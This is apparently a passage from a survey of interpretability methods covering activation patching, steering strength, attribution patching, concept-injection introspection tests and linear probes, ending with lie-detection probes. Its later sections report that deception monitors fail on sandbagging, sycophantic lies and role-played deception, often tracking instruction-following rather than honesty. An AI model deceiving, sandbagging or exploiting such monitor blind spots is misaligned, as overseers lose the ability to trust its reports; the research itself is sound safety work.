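A component's activation usually reflects many facts, so researchers often patch only one direction within it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that this can make a layer appear to carry information that the model does not use it for. They begin with a network that simply copies its input x to its output:

h = (x, 0, x)

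output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The signal passes through h₃. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Patching along h₃ from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives hidden activations of (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected.

Suppose a researcher patches along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two units and ignores h₃. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2·2 + 1 = 5. Variation in the disconnected unit switches on the dormant one. From the output alone, v appears to carry the input as well as h₃ does.

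Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the two-name task. They used DAS to find two directions for whether the correct name comes first or second, one in the MLP of layer 8 and one in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They then removed the part of each direction that later computations do not read. For the residual stream, they approximated this by keeping only what the copying heads read. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the patched model prefers the wrong name on average.

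| What they patched | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| the whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| the learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| only the part that later computations read | 14% | 128% |

In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. In the MLP, patching the learned direction had a large effect, but removing the disconnected part eliminated most of that effect. Patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the direction creates a new route instead of revealing one the model uses. They found such directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

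Alternatively, the MLP may contain two real signals that normally cancel. Grant and colleagues give an example in which the output is h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, and h₁ always equals h₂ in natural activations. The activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives an output of 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Copying only h₂ from the second into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and an output of −1. The patch makes h₂ look responsible for the sign, although h₃ and h₄ normally determine it. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out cancelling signals in GPT-2, but argue that strong signals that cancel almost exactly are unlikely to be common.

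Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard these effects as facts about how networks represent information, and argue that testing explanations by removing the disconnected part can rule out good ones. They apply this test to h₃ in the copying network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as genuinely carrying the signal. Patching 5 into 1 along h₃ gives 5, but only 1.8 once the disconnected part is removed.

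The figure of 1.8 depends on scaling. Removing part of the direction leaves a shorter vector, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and Wu and colleagues patch with it at that length. The patching formula that Makelov and colleagues use requires a vector of length 1. Rescaling to length 1 brings the output back to 5, although Wu and colleagues say it would widen the gap. The test still fails, because v also gives 5 when rescaled. Without rescaling, v keeps 40% of its effect and h₃ only 20%. The test cannot identify the genuine carrier in this network, because only one direction affects the single output. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs.

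Divergence from natural activations does not distinguish the two directions either. Natural activations in the copying network lie on the line (x, 0, x). The patch along h₃ ends up about 2.8 from this line and the patch along v about 2.4, so the supposedly genuine patch diverges more. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction depends on treating individual units as meaningful, since rotating the hidden layer would make v look like the genuine carrier. But they reply that components such as MLPs and attention heads do different jobs in real models, so the boundaries between them are less arbitrary.

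Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that lowering the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50% in the model's preference without changing its answer. This objection has less force here because their example starts near a tie, whereas GPT-2 favoured the correct name by about 33 to 1 on average. A 47% reduction in the logit difference lowers that to roughly 6 to 1.

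Their criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction might only make the model return the other prompt's answer. The two-name experiment does not have this problem, because the researchers tested the directions on new names and sentence templates.

The two groups agree that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position. When Wu and colleagues repeated the two-name experiment, they reached the same conclusion about the MLP and found that patching a direction in the residual stream changed the answer 70% of the time. The MLP result therefore supports the claim that changing a direction in the MLP can influence the answer, but not that GPT-2 normally uses the MLP to track the names. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions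 in the residual stream, where a signal can't bypass the patch as easily, and checking which earlier components write to the direction. Patching the whole component is another useful check, and here it was enough to cast doubt on the MLP's role.

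## Choosing how far to push an activation

In activation patching, the replacement determines how far the activation moves, whereas in steering the researcher sets the distance through the strength α in h + αv, where h is the activation and v is the steering direction. The strength therefore sets the width of the perturbation neighbourhood inside the model. A direction that seems to do nothing at low strength can change the answer at a higher strength, and can garble the output if the strength is increased further.

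### Putting strengths in the same units

A strength of 4 means different things in different papers. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) multiplies the raw difference between two activations by the strength, α. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) first scales that difference to a length of 1. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets the size of the push relative to the length of the activation it changes. If the activation has length 100 and the raw difference has length 20, a strength of 4 gives a push of length 80 in the first paper, 4 in the second and 400 in the third.

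| What α multiplies | Length of the push at α = 4 | Push relative to the activation |
|---|---|---|
| the raw difference | 80 | 0.8 |
| the difference scaled to length 1 | 4 | 0.04 |
| the difference scaled to the activation's length | 400 | 4 |

The last column gives the relative length of the push, α‖v‖/‖h‖, which readers can compare across papers. They can also compare the angle by which the push turns the activation. Transformers rescale an activation before each layer processes it, so its direction matters more than its length. A push at right angles to the activation turns it by 39° at a relative length of 0.8 and by 2° at 0.04.

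Relative length doesn't show whether ordinary text ever moves the activation that far along v. To check this, the researcher can record the activation's position along v on many ordinary prompts, take the standard deviation s of those positions, and report α‖v‖/s. A push of length 20 is less than one standard deviation if s is 30, but ten if s is 2. The two measures differ most for random directions. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so a push as long as an activation's typical distance from the mean is √768, or about 28, standard deviations along an average direction. A push that looks moderate by length can therefore be far off the data manifold, where harmful divergence is a bigger risk.

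### Plateaus

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) measured how GPT-2 small's output changes as an activation is moved further from its original value. They took activations from an early layer, rotated them in random directions, keeping their length fixed, and compared the model's next-word probabilities before and after. The probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, by which point the activation had moved by 68% of its length. They call this flat region an activation plateau. Rotations that started from a random vector instead of a real activation showed no plateau.

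Heimersheim and Mendel predicted plateaus based on the theory that networks store more features than they have dimensions and must suppress the resulting interference. They acknowledge that plateaus may have a simpler explanation, which is that a random vector is unlike anything the model normally processes.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) shifted a model's activation in a straight line from its value on one prompt to its value on another, using Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text ending in "was in", the output stayed nearly constant, jumped somewhere in the middle, and then stayed nearly constant again. Between two similar prompts, about a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the output changed at a roughly even rate.

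Janiak and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. The jump was sharper in larger models and models with more training, and absent in untrained ones. They conclude that activations lie in stable regions that correspond to differences in meaning. They saw similar results in several other model families, though not in Gemma. The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was weaker in the larger Qwen2 models.

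The effect of a push also depends on the layer where the researcher applies it. In GPT-2 Large, plateaus become flatter with each layer between the push and the measurement, and they disappear if the researcher holds the MLP outputs fixed. A strength that works at one layer may therefore be too weak at an earlier one.

When a small push along a direction has no effect, it is risky to conclude that the direction is irrelevant, because the push may have been too small to move the activation off a plateau.

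### Random directions and real ones

Heimersheim and Mendel also found that pushing an activation towards another real activation changed the output at a smaller angle than pushing it towards a random vector with the same covariance. This suggested that the model is especially sensitive to the directions it uses.

Heimersheim has since become less confident in this result. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) introduced a better random baseline and concluded that the old one was misleading. Lee (2024) explained in a post about the work that the problem was that the old directions involved subtracting the original activation, h. Moving a fraction α of the way from h to b gives (1 − α)h + αb, which scales down h as well as adding a multiple of b. The damage from replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions had looked abnormally large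 compared with the old baseline, but no longer did compared with the new one.

The gap between random and meaningful directions is clearer when the meaningful direction isolates one concept. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B, pushing an activation along the average difference between matched English and Mandarin prompts changes later activations at a much smaller angle than pushing it along the difference between two random prompts. Both directions come from real activations, so that alone can't explain the gap.

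Plateaus can also reveal that an artificial activation is unrealistic. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that activations assembled from a sparse autoencoder's features have no plateaus like those around real activations.

Two perturbations of equal length can affect the rest of the model very differently, so a random vector of the same length as a concept vector may be a poor control. If the concept vector changes the output and the random vector does not, the random vector may not have moved the activation off the plateau, the surrounding region where the output barely changes.

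### Estimating a patch from a gradient

Plateaus also cause trouble for a popular shortcut. Patching each component separately takes one run of the model per component, and a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives Chinchilla 70B 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. If a is the original activation, a′ its replacement and M the output measure, then

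estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∇M(a)

The formula assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate from a to a′. If the output is nearly flat around a, the initial rate is close to zero, however large the total change from a to a′ is.

Suppose the output is σ(10(α − 1)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function and α runs from 0 at the original activation to 1 at the replacement. The slope at α = 0 is 0.00045, so attribution patching predicts a change of about 0.0005. The true change is 0.5, about a thousand times as large. The slope at the replacement is 2.5, so an estimate made from there is five times too large.

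Averaging the gradient along the path repairs the estimate, because the total change in a smooth function is its average slope times the distance. At α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the slopes are 0.001, 0.009, 0.066, 0.452 and 1.966. Their average is 0.499. (Integrated Gradients uses the same idea for input features.)

Another correction uses curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. It adds ½δᵀHδ to the estimate, where δ = a′ − a and H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. The researcher can apply it once, at the starting point, or split the path into steps and apply it at the start of each.

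| Estimate of the change from α = 0 to α = 1 | Result |
|---|---|
| gradient at the start | 0.0005 |
| gradient and curvature at the start | 0.003 |
| gradient and curvature at the start of each of five steps | 0.45 |
| average of five gradients | 0.499 |
| true change | 0.5 |

The single curvature correction barely helps here, because the start of the path contains almost no information about the jump near the end. On a perfectly flat stretch, the gradient and curvature are both zero, so no correction computed there can recover the effect.

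Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified saturated attention as one of two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components. An attention head's weights level off near 0 and 1, much like the logistic function, so the gradient through a saturated weight is almost zero. Their improved method, AtP*, calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network.

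The other reason is that a component's direct effect on the output and its effect through later layers may have opposite signs and nearly cancel. A small error in estimating either effect can then make the estimated total far too small. AtP* therefore recomputes the estimates with the gradient through each layer blocked in turn, and averages their absolute values.

Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ranked components by estimated effect, patched them in that order, and counted the runs needed to find those with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative based on patching groups of components, and AtP* improved on it further. The test matches their recommended use of the method, as a filter before real patching. Overestimating a component's effect wastes one run, but if the estimate is too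 low, the component may never be checked. To limit that risk, they also patch random subsets of the remaining components and calculate how large a missed effect could be.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the curvature corrections with path averaging. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

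| Model and task | One gradient | Curvature, one step | Curvature, five steps | Average of ten gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, two names | 18% | 12% | 3% | 3% |
| Pythia-410M, two names | 22% | 47% | 18% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 52% | 43% | 41% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two names | 20% | 8% | 4% | not feasible |

In Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that a single correction overshot and doubled the error. Gemma's remaining 41% is surprising, since an exact average along the path would have no error. Ten points may be too few to approximate that average, but the five-step correction has almost the same error, so both errors may have the same cause.

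Zhang and Wang argue that the main error comes from the network's later response, not from the patched component's curvature. The curvature they measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the component's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They criticise AtP* for correcting only the local part of the error, but they left it out of their comparison because it works on different units. Kramár and colleagues, however, found that its attention fix greatly reduced the number of missed queries and keys. Local saturation could easily matter more for queries and keys than for the outputs of whole heads.

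Their corrections are also less practical than patching. By their count, even the single-step version takes two backward passes per head and prompt, while patching that head takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer. Their warning score, which divides the size of the curvature term by the size of the original estimate, may be more useful. In the logistic example it is 5, well above their threshold of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, that threshold flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. A researcher could patch the flagged components instead of correcting their estimates.

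### Asking a model whether it detects a push

Strength matters even more when the claim is about what a model can report about itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tests whether Anthropic's Claude models can detect when a researcher has added a concept to their activations. To get a vector for "bread", for example, Lindsey recorded the activation on "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other words. Lindsey told the model that a researcher would inject a "thought" on half the trials, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The injection began just before the question and continued throughout the reply.

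Lindsey tried injection strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers throughout each model. A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, reported an injection before using the concept word, and named the right concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at its best setting, a strength of 2 about two-thirds of the way through the model. A strength of 4 did about as well. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never reported one.

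Below this range, the model typically denied that there was an injection. Above it, as Lindsey describes, the concept dominated the reply. With "dust" injected, for example, the model described a faint speck of dust as if it were really there. At still higher strengths, it often produced garbled text. Injections at later layers sometimes led the model to report an injection only after it had used the word.

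Choosing the best setting from many tends to inflate its measured success rate. If ten settings each had a true rate of 15% and were each tested in 50 trials, the best would score about 23% on average. This probably isn't a large problem for Lindsey's result, because a slightly different prompt gave a detection rate of 18% in 50 further trials. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* avoids the problem by choosing the layer and strength on separate calibration data.

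Two groups have since repeated the experiment on open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 500 concepts and mainly studied Gemma 3 27B. Lederman and Mahowald used 821 concepts and two much larger models. Their ranges below run from the worst layer to the best.

| Model | Strength | Reports an injection | Also names the concept | False positives |
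|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 2 | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 2 | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.5 to 6 | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7 to 10 | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

The second row suggests that training a model to refuse also makes it deny injections it would otherwise report. Post-training also matters in another way, since before it Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one.

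Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. When Qwen reported an injection but named a specific wrong concept, it answered "apple" 75% of the time. Its correct answers could come from steering itself, which makes a model more likely to mention the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald support this explanation by showing that correct naming fell sharply when they stopped the injection before the reply began. Macar and colleagues also found that detection and naming depend on largely separate mechanisms, in different layers.

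### What success at middle strengths shows

Success only at middle strengths can come from a real ability to detect injections or from a bias towards answering "yes". If the ability is real, weak injections may be too faint to detect and strong ones overwhelming. But a model that can't detect injections can show the same pattern if stronger injections make it say "yes" more often and make its replies less coherent.

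| Strength | "Yes" among coherent replies | Coherent replies | Coherent "yes" among all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| 2 | 20% | 95% | 19% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| 8 | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |

The success rate in the last column peaks at a strength of 4. Trials without an injection would not expose the bias, because it is absent at zero strength. Lederman and Mahowald calculated detection rates among coherent replies only, and kept strengths at which as few as 5% of replies were coherent. They also required a peak detection rate of at least 25%, which favours strengths with high rates. Their percentages are therefore not comparable with those of Lindsey, who counts incoherent replies as failures.

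A better control is to ask other questions under the same injection. Lindsey used 20 questions whose answer is "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found no increase in "yes". Lederman and Mahowald used questions closer to the original. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to attribute an injection to another model as to itself. At layer 30 and a strength of 6, 29% of its coherent replies contained the claim that it felt as though it had hands. Its detection rate for injections at that setting was higher than its rate of making any of these false claims, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some detection remains after allowing for the bias.

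*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reached a more negative conclusion for small models, where a general shift towards "yes" explained the whole effect and raising the strength increased only that bias. According to the paper, this may not apply to models as large as Claude Opus 4. Macar and colleagues offer evidence against a bias along a single direction in Gemma 3 27B. They took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between them, then injected that difference with its sign reversed. The model detected both injections in 23% of pairs. If detection depended only on how far a vector pointed towards "yes", reversing the vector would have prevented it.

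Random vectors are a weaker control than they seem. In Lindsey's experiment, the model reported no injections until the random vectors were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then in only 9 of 100 trials. *Steering Awareness* trained a model to detect steering, and it correctly rejected noise of the same length as the concept vectors 94% of the time. Either result could mean that the model responds specifically to concepts, or that the noise stayed on a plateau and barely affected later layers. Matching the noise to the concept vectors by effect on later activations would help distinguish these explanations.

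*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) adds trials that alter the prompt without injecting anything into the activations. If a model also reports these as injected thoughts, its "yes" means only that something is unusual. *Latent Introspection* (2026) steers the model only on earlier text, so that the injection can't act directly on the words of the reply.

The larger-model results support only the claim that, at some layers and strengths, an injection changes the model's report by more than the known biases explain. They don't establish that the model can identify the injected concept by introspection, or that it can report on its ordinary internal states. An injection may be far outside the natural spread of activations, in which case detecting it is closer to noticing an anomaly than to recognising a concept. Failure at low strengths is equally hard to interpret, because a push that stays within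 a plateau has little effect on later layers.

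## Choosing the data on which a probe is trained and tested

A probe usually reads a model's activations without changing them, so its neighbourhood is the set of examples the researcher fits it to. Fitting a linear probe is a regression, like fitting LIME's surrogate, so the result depends on how the examples vary. In recent studies, probes that detected one kind of lie almost perfectly did little better than guessing on another.

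### How correlated examples turn a probe

A linear probe gives each coordinate of an activation a weight and adds up the results, so its weights form a direction in activation space. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to find a direction that separates two classes, uses

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the classes' average activations. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies within a class and how the coordinates vary together.

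Suppose a model's activations have two coordinates, each with a variance of 1 within each class. On average, true statements are one unit higher than false ones on the first coordinate and equal to them on the second, so Δμ = (1, 0). If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the probe's direction is (1, 0). If their correlation is 0.8, the formula gives (1, −0.8)/0.36, which points about 39° away from the first direction. This difference comes entirely from the choice of statements, since the model and the concept are the same in both cases.

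The second coordinate gets a negative weight, even though its average is the same for true and false statements, because it shares much of its noise with the first coordinate. Subtracting it cancels some of that noise. The table shows the benefit as AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that every false statement scores above every true one. The figures assume Gaussian activations.

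| Correlation in the test data | Probe fitted at correlation 0.8 | Probe fitted at correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| −0.8 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

The probe that takes the difference between the class averages scores 0.76 throughout. The tilted probe scores higher than that on data like its training data and lower on other data. But the difference between the class averages also depends on the training examples. If the true statements in the training set happened to be shorter than the false ones, it would partly measure length.

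Haufe and colleagues warned in 2014 that the weights of such classifiers, which neuroscientists fit to brain recordings, do not show where the signal is. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* illustrates the warning with two measurements, one equal to the target minus some noise and the other equal to the noise alone. Their sum is the target, so both get a weight of 1, although the second is unrelated to the target. Haufe's remedy is to calculate each measurement's covariance with the classifier's output, which for a linear probe is Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and w is the probe's weights. With a correlation of 0.8, multiplying the weights (1, −0.8) by Σ gives (0.36, 0), which restores the direction of the true class difference. The weights are fitted to read a property from one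 set of examples, so a researcher who adds them to an activation as a steering vector may push it in a direction the model doesn't use for that property.

### Ruling out memorisation

A flexible probe can reach high accuracy by memorising its examples. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to label each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task that could be solved only by memorisation, because each distinct word had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

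A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's high accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weaker evidence than the linear probe's that ELMo's activations encode grammar. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

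Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity may be easier to read from the first layer. If so, control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe's ability to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a similar objection, after a probing method that looked selective by other tests scored 74% on a control task.

Control tasks are still used, but each one rules out only the shortcut it is designed to test. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will make a patch succeed. Patches from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. To test this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was on average 0.284 higher in Llama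 3.1 8B and 0.263 higher in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone cannot explain their success.

### Removing a property to test whether the model uses it

Even a selective probe cannot show that the model uses the information the probe finds. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) test whether a model uses a property by removing it from the activations. They train a linear probe to predict the property, delete the directions the probe uses, and repeat with a new probe until it does no better than always guessing the most common label. They then measure how well the model does its usual task. As a control, they delete the same number of random directions.

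The table shows their results for BERT, which predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grammatical dependencies | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| parts of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| parts of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
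| named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| starts of phrases | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could easily detect where phrases start, but removing that information did not harm BERT's performance. Across the properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. The result for dependencies is weak evidence that BERT uses them, because the method deleted 738 of its 768 dimensions and deleting dimensions at random did nearly as much damage.

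The result also depends on the choice of examples. In the table, BERT could see the words it was predicting, whereas in training it mostly predicts hidden ones. On hidden words, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while random removal lowered it only to 57.5%. The property therefore no longer looks useless on that data, though the effect is small.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, object that removing a property can also delete whatever correlates with it. They prove that this can happen even when the property's own coordinates are enough for perfect accuracy, because many probes maximise the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. Logistic regression also tends towards the maximum-margin solution when the classes are separable.

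For example, suppose the first coordinate encodes the property and the second encodes what the model needs for its task. The positive examples are (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the negative ones are (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first coordinate alone classifies all four correctly with a margin of 1. The direction (1, 1)/√2 does so with a margin of 1.41, so the probe uses both coordinates. Deleting that direction turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), which erases the task information along with the property.

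Kumar and colleagues then trained classifiers that did not use the property, so removing it with a sound method should not have lowered their accuracy. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the property was the presence of words such as "never". Repeated removal reduced its accuracy to chance whenever the property correlated with the task label in the probe's training data. A researcher using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that the classifier had relied on those words.

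Elazar and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. After removal, they gave BERT the correct labels and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered to 93% or more for parts of speech but only to 74% for dependencies. Recovery is reassuring but inconclusive, because a label can substitute for a lost feature that correlates with it. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) replaces the repeated deletion with methods meant to remove the property more precisely, but even a precise method cannot separate two properties that always occur together in the data.

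### Truth probes on unfamiliar data

Researchers hope to use probes to monitor language models for lies, so much recent work tests whether a probe trained on one kind of falsehood detects others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel et al., 2026) trained probes on five kinds of statement, from definitions to facts about fictional worlds. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) trained a probe on simple facts that followed an instruction to be honest or deceptive, then tested it on ten deception datasets. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) trained on role-played deception and tested on concealed insider trading and on sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) trained on lies requested by a prompt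 and tested on up to three other kinds per model.

The third column of the table gives the AUROC when training and test data come from the same dataset.

| Study | Model | Same dataset | Different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | above 0.95 | about 0.55 on two kinds of lie |
| Natarajan and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets | 0.689 on average |
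| Yoo and Skapars | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 to 0.95 | 0.61 to 0.87 |
| Goyal and colleagues | four models, 24 to 72 billion parameters | 0.99 | 0.67 on average |

Two kinds of lie were difficult in Ying and colleagues' study. In the sycophantic lies, the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other kind, a prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so Ying and colleagues counted a true statement as the lie. On that second dataset, a probe would score near 0 if it tracked literal truth and near 1 if it tracked honesty in context. The probes scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither.

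Some probes transfer to kinds of data they were not trained on. Probes generalised well among Ying and colleagues' five kinds of statement, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple facts did better on MMLU, a set of exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. The probes transferred among three sets of factual questions but not between those and arithmetic or biology.

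Collecting more training examples of the same kind does not fix a probe's poor performance on other kinds. In Goyal and colleagues' tests, AUROC on new kinds of lie held steady up to about 560 training transcripts and then declined, while AUROC on the kind used in training kept rising.

### What explains the drop

The activations often still contain the information. Yoo and Skapars' probe, trained on role-play, had an AUROC of 0.706 on insider-trading reports and 0.606 on sandbagging, yet probes trained on those datasets separated honest from deceptive replies well. They also split the activations into principal components, the directions along which the role-play examples vary most. They chose 8 to 15 components using labels from each test dataset, but fitted the weights on role-play alone. This raised AUROC by more than 0.2 on both datasets. The role-play data could therefore support a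 better probe, but ordinary training also put weight on components that did not transfer.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, give the best evidence of what such probes track instead. They collected false answers from models playing characters such as a flat-earther, and true answers from the same models acting as ordinary assistants. A probe could separate these by recognising the character's prompt, so the researchers also placed both answers after that prompt. In a further test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

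| Training data | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Correct answer breaks the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| true and false facts | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| facts, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

In the first three training sets, true answers tended to follow the instructions, so the probes ranked false answers that followed instructions above true answers that didn't. Von Klinski and colleagues' own probe, in the last row, uses much the same facts as the first but includes cases where obeying means giving a false answer. Its perfect score on the last test is expected, because they built its training data to break the link between truth and compliance. Its improvement with the characters is stronger evidence that this helped,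 because the probe had not trained on them. Compliance explains only part of the results. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the last test and two similar ones but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

Natarajan and colleagues' results fit this account. They trained 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance on Gemma 2 9B and 71.0% on Llama 3.3 70B. The choice of facts explained 2.5% and 4.5%, respectively. These shares depend on how varied the instructions and facts were, but only the instruction distinguishes the two classes in this design. Picking the best instruction for each test dataset raised average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797. They used the test results to make that choice, so 0.797 is the highest average that choosing among these instructions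 could give.

The wording of replies can mislead in the same way. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examined a dataset in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. For Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. The paper therefore compared lies and honest replies that both consisted of "I do not know the answer." On these, directions built from role-played liars did no better than random directions on Llama. Al Zami and colleagues also built a direction from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, each followed by the same denial. This direction separated the identical replies on two of four models, and narrowly on a third.

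Such shortcuts may still work when the topic changes. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on lies about geography was perfect on science and history, but acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template that all the lies shared. Transfer can also depend on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on statements without "not" were near perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, while those from middle layers transferred well.

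Ying and colleagues could predict transfer almost exactly from the probes' directions. The ordinary cosine between two directions explained 56% of the variance in AUROC. A version that weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it explained 98%:

w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe B, trained on that data, is nearly perfect, a probe whose scores correlate strongly with B's will also do well. The formula therefore measures the mismatch precisely but does not show its cause, and it requires a probe already trained on the new data.

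In some cases a probe performs worse because of the activations themselves. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos to statements, translated them or changed their word order, then trained new probes on the altered versions. For simple facts in Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC began at 0.96 or higher and fell as the text became less probable under the model. Each probe was tested on the same kind of text it had trained on, so a mismatch between training and test data cannot explain the decline.

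### Training on several kinds of lie

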